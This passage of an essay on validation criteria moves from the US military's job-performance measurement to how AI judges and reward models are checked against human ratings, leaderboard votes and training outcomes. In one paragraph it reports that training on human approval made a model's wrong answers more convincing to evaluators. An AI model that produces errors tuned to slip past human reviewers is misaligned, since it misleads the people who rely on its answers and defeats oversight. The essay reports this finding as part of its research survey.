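The US military made an unusual effort to get a better criterion. Its Job Performance Measurement Project, which the National Research Council reviewed in 1991, grew out of dissatisfaction with training grades. The services had long used these grades to validate their aptitude battery because they were credible, reasonably reliable and already on file. The grades were also relevant, since training failures are expensive. But they came mainly from written tests, which do not show whether a recruit can handle equipment. The records could also be hard to interpret, as when trainees had taken the same test several times or been graded on group work.

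The project took as its benchmark a hands-on test, in which service members carried out tasks from their own jobs and examiners scored how they did them. Such tests are expensive and disrupt normal work. The services therefore also tried cheaper measures on the same people, to find out whether any of them could stand in for the hands-on test. These are the correlations with hands-on scores in nine Army jobs:

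| Army job | Written test of job knowledge | Written test of school knowledge | Performance rating |
|---|---|---|---|
| Infantryman | .44 | .40 | .28 |
| Cannon crewman | .41 | .36 | .25 |
| Tank crewman | .47 | .23 | .27 |
| Radio teletype operator | .56 | .39 | .28 |
| Vehicle and generator mechanic | .35 | .37 | .18 |
| Motor transport operator | .43 | .28 | .24 |
| Administrative specialist | .57 | .58 | .22 |
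| Medical specialist | .46 | .44 | .22 |
| Military police | .37 | .14 | .28 |

The job knowledge tests average .45, the school knowledge tests .35, and the ratings .25. The school knowledge tests covered only what the training classes had taught. In the Navy and the Air Force, supervisors' ratings correlated between .15 and .37 with hands-on scores. Colleagues' ratings correlated more strongly with those scores than supervisors' ratings did in three of the six jobs there, and less strongly in the other three.

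The Air Force also tried interviews, in which service members explained how they would do a task, sometimes with the tools in front of them. This let examiners cover tasks that were too dangerous, slow or expensive to perform. Interview scores correlated with hands-on test scores at .81 for air traffic controllers, .57 for avionic communications specialists and .54 for jet engine mechanics. The correlation may have been highest for air traffic controllers because their job consists largely of talking.

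Random error explains only part of the ratings' low correlation with the hands-on tests. The Council estimated a reliability of .72 for the hands-on test in one Navy job. If the Army tests were equally reliable, and the ratings had a reliability of .52, correcting for random error would raise the average correlation from .25 to about .41. The same correction for the job knowledge tests, with the reliability of .85 that the Council assumes for such a test, gives about .58.

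A hands-on test shows what soldiers can do while an examiner watches them, whereas a supervisor sees what they do day to day. The National Research Council suggests that the ratings may reflect effort, leadership and personal discipline, which matter to the services but which the hands-on tests leave out. Each measure may therefore miss something the other captures. The correlations alone can't show how much of the gap between the two measures comes from this difference and how much from bias in the ratings, so they don't establish that supervisors are bad at recognising good soldiers.

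A service that chose between the two cheap substitutes only by their agreement with the benchmark would choose the written test. But the aptitude battery that the services wanted to validate was also a written test, so verbal ability contaminates both, as it does the battery and the training grades. Using the written test as the criterion would therefore probably exaggerate the battery's validity.

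The Council proposes a more useful condition. A cheap measure is an adequate substitute for an expensive one if the services would choose the same predictors, and apply the same rules for selecting and assigning recruits, with either measure. A substitute could meet this condition even if the two measures correlate only modestly, and a fairly high correlation doesn't guarantee that it will.

### What the rifleman data add

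The hands-on tests were not a uniform standard either. Each job's test combined a number of tasks, and the tasks had little in common beyond belonging to the same job. The Marine Corps gave its riflemen each task twice, so the effect of random error can be estimated task by task. Here are five of the fifteen tasks, with their correlations with the General Technical aptitude score before and after correction for unreliability:

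| Task | Reliability | Observed correlation | Corrected correlation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Land navigation | .73 | .51 | .60 |
| First aid | .27 | .29 | .56 |
| Squad automatic weapon | .20 | .18 | .40 |
| Rifle, live fire | .45 | .13 | .19 |
| Hand grenades | .25 | .02 | .04 |

After correction for unreliability, first aid and land navigation depend on aptitude almost equally. First aid seemed to depend on it much less before the correction, probably mostly because the first-aid test was unreliable. Land navigation and live fire still differ after the correction.

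The correction is also uncertain where reliability is low. The corrected correlation of .40 for the squad automatic weapon assumes a reliability of .20. If the true reliability were .30, the corrected correlation would be .33. Only two of the fifteen tasks, land navigation and one on tactics, had a reliability above .60. The hands-on test was usable as a benchmark because of its total score, which depended on the weights experts had given the tasks.

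### The dispute over correcting ratings

Correcting a correlation for measurement error is uncontroversial when one of the variables is a marine's land navigation score, because the same marine did the same task twice. The correction is disputed for supervisors' ratings, because psychologists have argued for decades about whether a difference of opinion between two supervisors is measurement error.

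Murphy and DeShon argued against this use of interrater correlations in a 2000 paper, *Interrater correlations do not estimate the reliability of job performance ratings*. Suppose one supervisor watches a nurse with patients and another reads her paperwork. If she is kind and disorganised, they will disagree, and both will be right. Dividing a validity coefficient by the square root of .52 treats all of that disagreement as random. *Rater source factors represent important subcomponents of the criterion construct space, not rater bias* makes a similar argument about bosses, peers and subordinates, describing their differing ratings as "alternative, perhaps equally valid perspectives".

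Schmidt, Viswesvaran and Ones replied to Murphy and DeShon in the same year. In a separate 2000 article, Viswesvaran and Ones made the case for treating disagreement between raters as error. They argue that a science needs observers who can agree, and that if ratings were specific to each rater, there would be no basis for validating a test, evaluating a training programme or awarding merit pay. This is a strong reason to want supervisors to agree, but it does not show that their disagreements are random.

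Shen and colleagues have a more practical argument. An employer uses a test for the benefit of the whole organisation, and the people it hires may work for any of several supervisors. The employer therefore needs to predict the part of the ratings that different supervisors would share, and the correlation between two supervisors estimates the size of that part. This works whether the rest is random error or a legitimate difference in perspective. The drawback is that the criterion excludes the nurse's kindness if only one supervisor ever sees her with her patients.

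LeBreton, Scherer and James (2014), in *Corrections for Criterion Reliability in Validity Generalization*, criticized the correction for the results it produces. Earlier research had found that selection methods could account for roughly 16% of the variance in job performance, but many recent studies credited a single predictor with 16–36% of the variance in some aspect of performance. LeBreton and colleagues attributed much of this improvement to psychologists' willingness to correct with very low reliabilities. To test this, they applied the corrections to several predictors together and got a total that they considered implausible.

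Shen and colleagues reprint corrected validities of .54 for work samples, .51 for mental ability tests, .51 for structured interviews and .41 for integrity tests. If these four predictors did not overlap, together they would explain 98% of the variance in job performance, which is the sum of the squared validities. Without the correction for unreliability, the sum is 52%. The predictors do overlap, as Shen and colleagues emphasize in their reply. An interview, for instance, can assess integrity, intelligence or both, which makes it hard to say how much it adds to tests of either. The real total must be lower than 98%, but how much lower depends on overlaps that psychologists have trouble estimating.

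Shen and colleagues conclude that the right correction depends on the question. A psychologist needs no correction to explain the ratings employees actually received, but has to correct for unreliability to explain their true performance. Estimating how well a test would work among applicants also requires a correction for range, because applicants vary more than the people already hired. This seems sensible, as long as "true performance" is not taken too literally. The corrected coefficient estimates how strongly the test relates to what supervisors agree on, and supervisors can agree with each other and still be wrong about performance.

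To get a realistic figure without the corrections, Foster and colleagues would compare the variance a test explains with the part of the variance in ratings that is due to the employee, which they put at about 25%. Their reason is that a test taken before hiring cannot predict the habits of a supervisor the applicant has never met. For complex jobs, mental ability tests have an observed correlation of .32 with ratings, so they explain about 10% of the total variance, or 40% of the employee's part.

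The arithmetic is the same as for a corrected validity, although the result looks more modest. Explaining 40% of the variance means a correlation of about .64, which is what the usual formula gives for a reliability of .25. Foster and colleagues have in effect made a larger correction than the one LeBreton and colleagues object to, but their point about the ceiling is still useful. A weak correlation with one person's ratings may reflect flaws in the ratings more than flaws in the test.

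### What is left of the ratings

Supervisor ratings are more than mere opinion, despite these criticisms. In the Job Performance Measurement Project, ratings correlated positively with hands-on scores in every job, though often weakly. In *Is there a general factor in ratings of job performance?*, Viswesvaran, Schmidt and Ones (2005) examined 90 years of studies to see why employees who get high ratings on one aspect of their work tend to get high ratings on others. One explanation is halo, the tendency of a supervisor's overall impression to colour each separate rating. A general factor remained after they controlled for halo and three other sources of measurement error, so some employees do seem to be better all round, and supervisors can recognise this.

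An employer can recover more of this information only by asking more people. In the second data set of Scullen and colleagues, 25% of the variance reflected performance, 53% the individual rater's tendencies and 18% random error. If one rater answers four questions about the same aspect of a manager's work, averaging the answers removes most of the random error but none of the rater's tendencies, and the share of variance that reflects performance rises from 25% to about 29%. If four raters answer one question each, and their tendencies are unrelated, the share rises to about 57%.

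Real raters may fall well short of this. Foster and colleagues cite an estimate, from different data, of only about 30% after averaging over several raters in the same position. One possible reason is that people in the same position share a point of view, and averaging their ratings doesn't remove it.

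## Human ratings and votes as the criterion

People's ratings of AI answers most closely correspond to supervisors' ratings of employees. According to Chehbouni and colleagues, researchers rely mainly on agreement with such ratings to show that an AI judge works. The ratings may be scores from annotators, choices between two answers, or a public leaderboard that combines many such choices.

### How a study with human ratings works

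Many studies use SummEval, a benchmark of news summaries that human annotators scored for relevance, consistency, fluency and coherence. Researchers have an AI judge score the same summaries and correlate its scores with the annotators'. A high correlation means the judge ranks the summaries in much the same order as the annotators did. The scores themselves may still differ, because adding one point to every score the judge gives doesn't change the correlation.

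The judge and the annotators may also have had different instructions. For fluency, SummEval's annotators considered whether individual sentences were well written and grammatical, and they scored five summaries side by side from 1 to 5. Chehbouni and colleagues looked at three studies that tested AI judges against these scores. One gave the judge no definition of fluency. Another wrote its own definition and used a scale from 1 to 3. The third kept the original definition but described the lowest score as "disfluency", a term for a speech disorder. None of the three had the judge compare five summaries at once. A low correlation in such a study may come from the different instructions rather than a poor judge.

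A judge can agree with people better than they agree with each other and still be mediocre. Suppose two annotators' scores correlate only .40, because each annotator has personal habits and makes random errors. A judge that perfectly measured what the annotators have in common would correlate √.40, or .63, with either of them. A judge that correlates .50 with each annotator agrees with them more than they agree with each other, but misses more than a third of the variance they share. Chehbouni and colleagues cite evidence that a judge's correlation can look inflated when human labels are uncertain, and comparing it with the correlation between annotators may be part of the reason.

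### How much surface form can predict

A judge that agrees with people's choices on 75% of pairs of answers does better than coin tosses, which would achieve 50%, but a crude rule, such as always preferring the longer answer, might also do much better than a coin. In *A Judge Should Know What Changed*, Chen, Chen and colleagues (2026) measured how well such rules do. They built predictors that used only the surface form of an answer, including its length, punctuation, formatting and number of hedging words such as "perhaps", and tested how often these picked the answer that each public label set marks as better.

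| Label set | Where the labels come from | Pairs | Accuracy of the surface predictor |
|---|---|---|---|
| MT-Bench | People's votes | 2,575 | 67.4% |
| RewardBench | How the pair was built | 2,985 | 62.4% |
| RewardBench 2 | How the pair was built | 5,926 | 62.4% |
| RM-Bench | How the pair was built | 3,981 | 54.7% |

Only MT-Bench's labels are human votes, and they were the easiest to predict. If two people agreed on 80% of such pairs, a predictor that uses only surface features would get more than halfway from chance to human agreement. A judge's 75% agreement would then be much less impressive than it looks. Chen and colleagues recommend that anyone who reports a judge's agreement with a label set also report the best surface predictor's agreement with it.

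Human labels are not always this predictable. A fifth set, HelpSteer2, contains people's ratings of single answers, and the surface predictors' agreement with them, corrected for chance, was only .07. Chen and colleagues suspect that scoring answers singly makes labels look less predictable than they are, because the same test gave values of only .07 to .30 across the five sets. But those values are corrected for chance, and the percentages for pairs are not. With the same correction, MT-Bench's 67.4% becomes .35, compared with .30 for its single answers, and RewardBench and RM-Bench are less predictable in pairs than in single answers. HelpSteer2's ratings may therefore really be hard to predict from surface features.

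The 67.4% also doesn't show that voters chose answers for their length or formatting. A longer answer may explain more and a numbered list may be easier to follow, so the predictor may partly be detecting real quality. Chen and colleagues acknowledge that they cannot tell whether MT-Bench's voters largely prefer longer answers or whether their own account of such labels is incomplete. They also had little success transferring a surface predictor from one set to another, which suggests that much of the pattern is specific to each set.

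An experiment could settle the matter by changing an answer's length while keeping its content the same, but this is hard to do. In a separate part of their study, Chen and colleagues had a model pad scientific sentences with supposedly empty phrases. Their annotators often objected, because a phrase like "as is well known" makes a claim that the evidence may not support. After the researchers screened out such phrases, two annotators almost always accepted the longer sentences as making the same claim. The third still thought most of them claimed more, apparently because a more precise description changes what a sentence asserts.

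Controlling length when building a label set can also go wrong. RewardBench was meant to keep the better answer no longer than the worse one, presumably to stop a judge from succeeding by preferring long answers. Chen and colleagues found that the better answer is still longer in 40.3% of the released pairs, so a judge that always chose the shorter answer would be right on the other 59.7%. The better answer was harder to predict from length in RM-Bench, which combined every pair with three levels of style.

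Asking people a narrower question leaves less room for style to affect the criterion. Chen and colleagues made small edits to scientific sentences, such as deleting "may" or changing "some" to "all". Three annotators then said whether each edited sentence claimed more than the evidence supported, and pairs of annotators agreed 85% of the time on average. The researchers kept the edits whose effect a majority confirmed and used them to test seven AI judges, most of them small models. The judges kept their verdict after 94.5% of harmless edits, such as formatting changes, but changed it after only 32% of the edits that altered the claim. They noticed only 21% of deleted hedges. A judge could do well on ordinary votes despite this weakness, because few votes depend on a single word.

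### A leaderboard as the criterion

Developers can also check an AI judge on whole models. They average its scores for each model and compare the resulting ranking with a leaderboard. The best-known leaderboard, Chatbot Arena, started in 2023. As *Peeking Behind Closed Doors* (2025) describes it, users write a prompt, read answers from two anonymous models and choose the one they find more helpful. A statistical method called the Bradley–Terry model then turns the votes into scores, allowing for the strength of each model's opponents. On the usual scale, the chance that model A beats model B is:

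1 / (1 + 10^((B's score − A's score)/400))

A lead of 100 points therefore means winning about 64% of the votes, leaving out ties.

Averaging over many votes removes most of the random error, but the number of models still limits how precise the comparison can be. If a judge's scores correlate .90 with the leaderboard across 20 models, the 95% confidence interval runs from about .76 to .96. Another judge with a correlation of .85 could easily be just as good.

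More votes also don't remove a preference that most voters share. *Peeking Behind Closed Doors* warns that developers may fit their models to the formats and subjects popular on Chatbot Arena, but it does not measure how much this happens. MT-Bench's votes make the warning plausible, since they too are choices between two answers.

*The Leaderboard Illusion* (Singh, Nan and colleagues, 2025) reports a different problem with how models reached the leaderboard. It found that a few companies could test many versions of a model privately and publish only the best result. In one month before the release of Llama 4, Meta had 27 versions in private testing. The study combined data on 2 million votes and 243 models from January 2024 to April 2025.

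Suppose all 27 versions were equally good and each score had a standard error of 10 points. The highest score would then be about 20 points too high on average, by chance alone. Collecting new votes for the winning version would remove this error. But the versions probably differed, and a company that keeps the one voters like best also selects for whatever pleases voters, possibly including length and tone. New votes would not correct for this selection.

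The voters' taste for a certain style is a bigger problem than luck in validating a judge, because it favours judges that reward the same style. Luck lowers every judge's correlation with the votes by about the same proportion.

Singh and colleagues also found no guarantee that the version of a model on the leaderboard was the one available to the public. If the two differ, a developer who runs a judge on the public version is comparing the judge's scores for one model with people's votes for another.

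The companies have unequal access to the site, much as salespeople have unequal territories. Models from OpenAI or Google appeared in up to 34% of a day's comparisons, about ten times the highest rate for the Allen Institute for AI, a nonprofit. Over the whole period, Google's models received an estimated 19.2% of the data and OpenAI's 20.4%, compared with 29.7% for 83 open-weight models together. More comparisons make a score more precise without directly favouring anyone, but the companies can also use the prompts and votes to train their models.

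To estimate this advantage, Singh and colleagues trained models on different mixtures of data. Raising the share of Chatbot Arena data from 0 to 70% increased the win rate on ArenaHard, a test built from the same kind of prompts, from 23.5% to 49.9%. They interpret this as evidence of overfitting to the leaderboard. Part of the gain could also be real improvement, because the prompts come from people who wanted an answer. ArenaHard cannot distinguish these explanations, and doing so would require a test unrelated to Chatbot Arena.

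Several of the researchers work at Cohere, a company with its own models on the leaderboard, and they began the study after noticing that one of those models appeared less often than they expected. In December 2024, after the researchers' first enquiries, the organisers promised consistent sampling in a published policy. Singh and colleagues say they still saw differences afterwards. They accept that companies have good reasons to test models privately, and that some of the problems may have developed gradually as the organisers made concessions to large companies. Their main proposal is to publish every score, including those of private versions. Anyone using the leaderboard as a criterion could then at least see how many versions a company had tried.

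### Errors that people don't notice

Voters can only penalise mistakes they notice. People often ask a question because they don't know the answer, which makes plausible errors hard for them to spot. In those cases, votes are a deficient criterion for accuracy.

Suppose a developer has 100 pairs of answers, with one correct answer in each pair. Voters notice the error in 50 pairs and choose correctly. In the other 50 they choose the more confident answer, which is wrong in 30 cases. A judge that always picks the correct answer will agree with the votes on only 70 pairs. A second judge that picks the correct answer in the same 50 pairs as the voters, and the more confident answer in the rest, will agree with the votes on all 100. The developer will probably choose the second judge, although it is right on only 70 pairs.

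Training on human approval could make this worse by rewarding errors that people miss. In 2024 Wen and colleagues reported that such training had made a model's wrong answers more convincing to human evaluators. Voters judging such a model's answers will overlook more of the errors, so their votes will be a poorer criterion for validating an AI judge meant to detect those errors.

Guerdan and colleagues found in simulations that errors by human raters had only a modest effect on which judge a developer would select, even when raters were wrong 30% of the time. But they assumed that only the people made these errors, in which case the errors affect all the judges' scores about equally. In the example of the 100 pairs, the second judge looks better than the first because it shares the voters' errors. The simulations therefore suggest that careless raters do little harm, but they don't cover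 answers that mislead both people and judges.

### When more than one answer is reasonable

A rater who has noticed everything relevant may still think two answers are reasonable, but most studies make raters choose one. Guerdan and colleagues compare this *forced choice* with asking raters to mark every answer they consider reasonable, which they call a *response set*.

For example, suppose a company wants to know whether a comment is toxic. Among its raters, 30% think that only "yes" is reasonable, 30% think that only "no" is, and 40% would accept either. If everyone in the last group answers "no" when forced to choose, 30% of raters answer "yes" and 70% answer "no". With response sets, 70% would have marked "yes" as reasonable. If the company's policy is to remove any comment that at least half of raters think it reasonable to call toxic, the company should remove this one but would keep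 it if it relied on the forced choices.

The company can't fix this with a better analysis of the forced choices, because the same 30–70 split would arise if 70% of raters firmly believed the comment was harmless, and then the company should keep the comment. Guerdan and colleagues proved that, even without rater error, forced choices reveal the response sets only if the options cover every combination that raters might endorse. A "maybe" option would meet that condition here, provided raters always chose it when they found both answers reasonable.

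Forced choices can also favour the wrong judge. A judge that leans towards "no" will agree with the majority on the ambiguous comment and one that leans towards "yes" will not, even though both answers are defensible and the second judge is more useful for the company's policy. In the simulations, the usual agreement measures became unreliable when people and judges leaned in opposite directions.

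The choice of agreement measure also matters. A *hit rate* counts how often the judge's most common answer matches the most common human answer. *Kullback–Leibler divergence* compares the proportions of people and of repeated judge runs that give each answer, for example 30% "yes" from people and 45% from the judge. Its result depends on which set of proportions comes first. Other measures use response sets. One is the average squared difference between the share of people and the share of judge runs that accept each answer.

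Guerdan and colleagues tried these measures on Civil Comments, a public dataset of human toxicity ratings, with five commercial models as judges. Their data merged "not toxic" with "hard to say", and nobody knows what share of the raters in that merged group would also have accepted "toxic" as an answer. The researchers therefore tried several values for this share and calculated, for each one, how often a judge's decision to keep or remove a comment matched the decision that the raters' response sets would imply.

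| Assumed share who would also accept "toxic" | Claude Sonnet 3.5 | Mistral Small |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | .61 | .06 |
| 10% | .66 | .26 |
| 20% | .68 | .52 |
| 30% | .55 | .84 |
| 40% | .42 | 1.00 |

The developer would choose Claude Sonnet 3.5 in every row if they used the hit rate. Kullback–Leibler divergence in one direction would lead to the same choice, but reversing the order of the comparison would change it to Mistral Small in every row. With an assumed share of zero, that change would cut the proportion of matching decisions from .61 to .06.

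Mistral Small's figures look like those of a judge that calls nearly every comment toxic. As the assumed share rises, more comments count as toxic, so more of these verdicts count as correct. If this is right, the 1.00 in the last row is little evidence of how well Mistral Small judges. To find out which row describes the real raters, the developer would have to ask at least some of them for response sets, because no measure of agreement can show it.

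The final version of *Validating LLM-as-a-Judge Systems under Rating Indeterminacy* (Guerdan, Barocas and colleagues, 2025) covers 11 rating tasks and nine commercial models. Judges selected by the standard methods performed up to 31% worse than those selected with response sets. The difference may be much smaller for less ambiguous tasks.

Better questions can also save money. In the simulations of the first version, three forced-choice ratings per item led to better selections of judges than one. But when the options were unambiguous, one rating did as well as three, so using unambiguous options would cut the number of ratings needed by two thirds.

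### When the judge and the rater use the same source

A judge's scores and a person's ratings may also agree because both depend on the same text. *"Mirror" Large Language Model Evaluations of Depression are Criterion Contaminated* measured how much difference this can make. The language models in the study rated people, not AI outputs, but the design shows what happens when a predictor and its criterion share a source.

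Each of 110 participants had two interviews. One covered their life broadly, including education, relationships and health. The other consisted of ten yes-or-no questions about symptoms of depression, and the number of symptoms present in this interview was the criterion. Language models estimated that number once from each interview.

| Model | Correlation using the symptom interview | Correlation using the life history |
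|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 Turbo | .90 | .57 |
| GPT-4o | .90 | .56 |
| Llama-3 70B | .88 | .63 |

With the symptom interview, a model mainly had to recognise whether the participant had answered yes or no. The study therefore treats the high correlations as evidence of reliability, showing that the model can replace a second person scoring the same interview. They are not independent evidence that the model can recognise depression.

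The symptom interview might still have given the models better information about depression. The study tested this with a separate questionnaire that the participants had filled in themselves. The large advantage disappeared, with GPT-4 Turbo's estimates correlating .53 with the questionnaire when based on the symptom interview and .55 when based on the life history. With rank correlations, however, the symptom interview remained somewhat ahead for all three models, for example .61 against .55 for GPT-4 Turbo. Most of the original difference probably came from the shared source, but perhaps not all of it.

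In most studies of AI judges, the judge and the human raters read the same answer. The text contains everything needed to judge whether the answer is fluent, but not everything needed to judge whether it is true or whether its advice will work. On those questions, a confident tone may influence both the judge and the raters, and their agreement would then partly reflect the tone.

A developer could get a more independent criterion by having experts check each claim against the original documents, without showing those documents to the judge. The judge's scores would probably correlate less with the experts' ratings than with ordinary votes, but the correlation with the experts would be better evidence that the judge can recognise a true answer.

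## Experiments that select or train with a judge and measure the result

A developer can also test an AI judge by using it and measuring the result. In a selection experiment, a model writes several answers to each prompt, the judge picks one, and the developer measures how good the picked answers are. In a training experiment, the judge's scores serve as the reward, and the developer measures how good the trained model is. Both experiments test what developers want judges for more directly than measuring agreement with human labels does.

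The developer still needs a way to measure the outcome, such as people's votes, software tests, questions with known answers or another model's scores. This measure is the criterion, and it can be as flawed as any other. Experiments differ in what they use the judge for and in which criterion measures the outcome, and a good result may not carry over when either changes.

### Picking the best of four answers

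Landesberg tested selection on 5,000 prompts from Chatbot Arena, each with four candidate answers. Two answers came from the same Llama model, one from that model with different instructions, and one from a larger Llama model. GPT-5 scored every answer from 0 to 100, and Landesberg compared its picks with each answer's stored reference score.

The main result is the *recovery rate*, the share of the possible gain over a random pick that the judge achieves. Suppose four answers are worth .90, .70, .69 and .68. A random pick is worth .74 on average and a perfect pick .90, so the possible gain is .16. A judge whose picks are worth .82 on average gains .08, so its recovery rate is 50%.

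GPT-5's scores correlated .47 with the reference scores, higher than the average of .28 that Schmitt and colleagues found for hiring tests. But GPT-5's picks recovered only 21.0% of the possible gain. It chose the best answer for 31.6% of prompts, compared with the 25% expected from picking at random.

The reason is that most of the variation lay between prompts. Some questions got good answers from every model and others got poor answers from every model. These differences made up 81% of the variance in the reference scores and 74% of the variance in GPT-5's scores. They raise the overall correlation, but they are useless for choosing among four answers to the same question. When Landesberg compared answers only with others to the same prompt, the correlation fell to .27. The overall figure splits into two parts:

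overall correlation = √(.74 × .81) × .53 + √(.26 × .19) × .27 = .41 + .06

The .53 is the correlation between the prompts' average scores and can be calculated from the other numbers. Only .06 of the overall correlation of .47 comes from telling apart answers to the same prompt, so a judge without this ability would still have reached .41 with the same variances.

If scores were normally distributed and had no ties, the recovery rate would equal the within-prompt correlation, or 27% here. GPT-5 fell short of this at least partly because it used only about 20 different scores. It gave two answers to the same prompt the same score in 67% of comparisons, and ties were broken at random.

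Asking GPT-5 to compare two answers directly reduced ties from 60% to 4% on 7,000 pairs and raised recovery from 21% to 61%, although 500 of these pairs included a deliberately bad answer. The advantage disappeared in small tests with four answers per prompt, where the judge compared every pair. GPT-4.1-mini recovered 12% of the possible gain this way and 26% by scoring answers one at a time.

The choice of candidate answers also strongly affects a judge's measured performance. Landesberg's data included a fifth, deliberately unhelpful answer to each prompt. Including it in the analysis raised GPT-5's overall correlation from .47 to .82 and its recovery rate from 21% to 67%, although the judge was no better at telling the four ordinary answers apart. A developer who tests a judge on a mixture of good and terrible answers will overestimate how well it can choose between good ones.

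The study also tried five other judges on 500 of the prompts:

| Judge | Overall correlation | Within-prompt correlation | Recovery |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2 | .87 | .70 | 69.4% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | .59 | .42 | 47.7% |
| GPT-4.1-mini | .56 | .47 | 43.6% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | .47 | .27 | 23.8% |
| Llama 3.3 70B | .31 | .23 | 18.6% |

The overall correlation is higher than the within-prompt correlation for every judge, as Landesberg stresses. But the overall correlation also ranks the five judges in the same order as the recovery rate, and the within-prompt correlation doesn't. With only five judges, this could easily be chance. Still, the overall correlation may be less misleading for a developer choosing between judges on the same prompts than for one deciding whether a single judge is good enough to use.

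### Where the reference scores came from

These results depend on the reference scores, which Landesberg took as given from an earlier evaluation pipeline. Landesberg acknowledges that the scores are only a proxy for true quality, so the study has a criterion problem too.

The reference scores may come from an earlier paper, *Causal Judge Evaluation* (Landesberg and Narayan, 2025), which also started with 5,000 Chatbot Arena prompts and used what appear to be the same five sources of answers. Its reference scores were GPT-5's ratings, one per answer. Neither paper confirms that the later study reused these ratings, but the match makes it likely.

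If it did, the main experiment compared GPT-5 with itself, and the correlation of .47 would reflect reliability more than validity. It would also be surprisingly low. GPT-5.2 reached .87 on a sample of the same prompts, and GPT-5 recovered 79.8% of the possible gain in a small test on 40 prompts when it scored answers one at a time. Both results are oddly high compared with the main experiment's, and the paper doesn't explain why. The 21.0% is therefore weak evidence about how well GPT-5 can judge.

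The distinction between overall and within-prompt correlation doesn't depend on who supplied the reference scores. Landesberg also found a gap, though a smaller one, on 512 mathematics problems where every answer was either right or wrong. The overall correlation was .38, the within-prompt correlation was .30 and the recovery rate was 30%.

Landesberg and Narayan used a judge for a different purpose, ranking the five systems. A cheap model, GPT-4.1-nano, scored all the answers, and its average scores put 90.9% of pairs of systems in the same order as GPT-5's did. Four of the ten pairs included the deliberately unhelpful system, which makes this result less impressive. But it fits the expectation that errors on single answers largely cancel out when a developer averages thousands of scores.

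### Predicting the result without running the experiment

Training a model with every candidate judge is expensive, so developers want a cheaper test that predicts how the training will turn out. This is usually a benchmark of answers already labelled better or worse, and a judge's accuracy is the share of labels it gets right. Studies of how well the benchmark predicts training results use this accuracy as the predictor, and each judge contributes one data point.

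Frick, Li and colleagues (2024) report an early experiment of this kind in *How to Evaluate Reward Models for RLHF*. In RLHF, reinforcement learning from human feedback, a model is trained with a judge of people's preferences, called a reward model. They measured reward models with 12 metrics in 12 domains, used the reward models to train language models, and had people on a large public platform vote on the results. These votes were the criterion. Some of the labels used to compute the metrics were also people's preferences, so a preference for long answers could have influenced both the predictor and the criterion.

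*RM-Bench* (2024) used reward models for best-of-n selection and measured the results on programming and mathematics problems. Reward models that scored higher on the benchmark also tended to pick better answers.

Malik, Pyatkin and colleagues (2025), in *RewardBench 2*, covered both selection and training. Their benchmark has 1,865 prompts, and for most of them the judge must pick the one correct answer from four. Most of the prompts come from real users and had not appeared in earlier benchmarks. The researchers also checked that none overlapped with twenty widely used tests of language models, so that the same questions would not appear in both the predictor and the criterion.

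For selection, one language model wrote 16 answers to each question from seven public tests, which covered areas including mathematics, programming, general knowledge and following instructions. Each of 113 reward models then selected the answers it rated highest. The reward models' accuracy on the benchmark correlated .87 with the average test score their selections would have earned.

That is a very high validity coefficient, but the reward models ranged from poor to excellent, and a developer usually chooses from a shortlist of good ones. If the shortlist's accuracies were a third as spread out as the full set's, a correlation of .87 would shrink to about .51, assuming the same linear relationship and scatter throughout.

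Two parts of the benchmark correlated less than the others with scores on the seven tests. One checks whether a judge notices answers that drift off topic, and the other checks whether it treats equally correct answers alike. Malik and colleagues point out that none of the seven tests directly measures these skills, so the low correlations don't make the two parts worthless. In psychologists' terms, the tests are a deficient criterion. A developer who dropped both parts to raise the correlation would be fitting the benchmark to a flawed criterion, which is what Gulliksen complained about.

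In the training experiment, the researchers used each of 17 reward models to train the same starting model, then ran similar tests on the results. The starting model averaged 54.1 on these tests, and a comparable model trained directly on preference data, without a separate reward model, averaged 60.3. Very poor reward models gave worse results, but all those that scored between 49.8 and 68.5 on the benchmark produced models that performed about as well as the comparable model, provided they suited the starting model. Within that range, a reward model's accuracy did little to predict how well the trained model performed.

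Reward models did much worse when they were built on a different model from the one being trained, or trained on different kinds of prompts. Several of the highest scorers on the benchmark hardly improved the trained model. Even a small difference in origin could matter. The starting model, Tulu 3 8B, comes from the same base model as Llama 3.1 8B Instruct, yet a reward model built on Llama 3.1 8B Instruct worked poorly for training Tulu 3 8B.

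Since the final tests were similar in both experiments, most of the difference probably comes from using the judges for training rather than selection. Scores on other benchmarks also predicted the results of selection well and the results of training poorly. A developer can therefore use benchmark accuracy to avoid bad judges, but needs a training run to choose among the better ones.

### The starting model as a sales territory

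A poor training result can come from the judge or from the starting model. A judge paired with an unsuitable starting model may look worse than an equally accurate judge paired with a more suitable one. This is opportunity bias, as when salespeople are compared by their sales although some have poorer territories.

Razin, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *What Makes a Reward Model a Good Teacher?*, explain one way this happens. A model learns from the differences between its answers' rewards. If the judge gives nearly the same reward to all the answers the model is likely to write, the model has little to learn from, even if the judge ranks them perfectly.

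The researchers call the spread of these rewards the *reward variance*. They proved that the time a model needs for a given improvement has a lower limit, which grows as the variance shrinks:

minimum training time ∝ 1 / ∛(average reward variance)

For example, suppose a judge ranks every answer correctly. One starting model writes four equally likely answers that receive scores of .50, .51, .52 and .53. Another writes four equally likely answers that receive .1, .4, .6 and .9. The variance is .000125 for the first model and .085 for the second, which is 680 times as high. Other things being equal, the minimum training time is then nearly nine times as long for the first model, although the same judge is 100% accurate in both cases.

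Accuracy measures whether better answers get higher rewards, while reward variance affects how fast the model can learn. Razin and colleagues proved that, in a simplified setting where each possible answer has its own adjustable probability, training with a perfectly accurate judge can be arbitrarily slower than training with one that gets almost everything wrong. They also proved that the best judge for one starting model may not be the best for another. Real language models can't adjust each answer's probability separately, but their experiments with models of up to 8 billion parameters agreed with the theory. In some cases a model improved more by training on an imperfect judge than by training on the true reward.

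This last result shows that the quality of a trained model is a risky criterion for a judge's accuracy, because an experiment could rank a flawed judge above a perfectly accurate one. The length of the training run also matters, because an accurate judge whose rewards vary little might catch up with more training.

Reward variance contaminates the criterion if the developer wants to know which judge recognises good answers, because the starting model affects the result. But if the developer wants a judge to train one particular model, a suitable spread of rewards is part of what makes the judge useful. The result then applies to that model, and there is no reason to expect it to hold for others.

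Malik and colleagues gave all 17 reward models the same starting model. The conditions were equal, but they still favoured judges suited to that model, just as giving every salesperson the same territory favours those who speak the local language. Testing each judge with two or three starting models would show how much the ranking depends on the choice. A check that needs less compute is to have the judge score a few hundred of the starting model's answers before training and see how much the scores vary. This also helps with a second problem that Razin and colleagues mention. Most benchmarks measure accuracy on other models' answers, and a judge may be less accurate on the answers it will score during training.

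### When software tests decide

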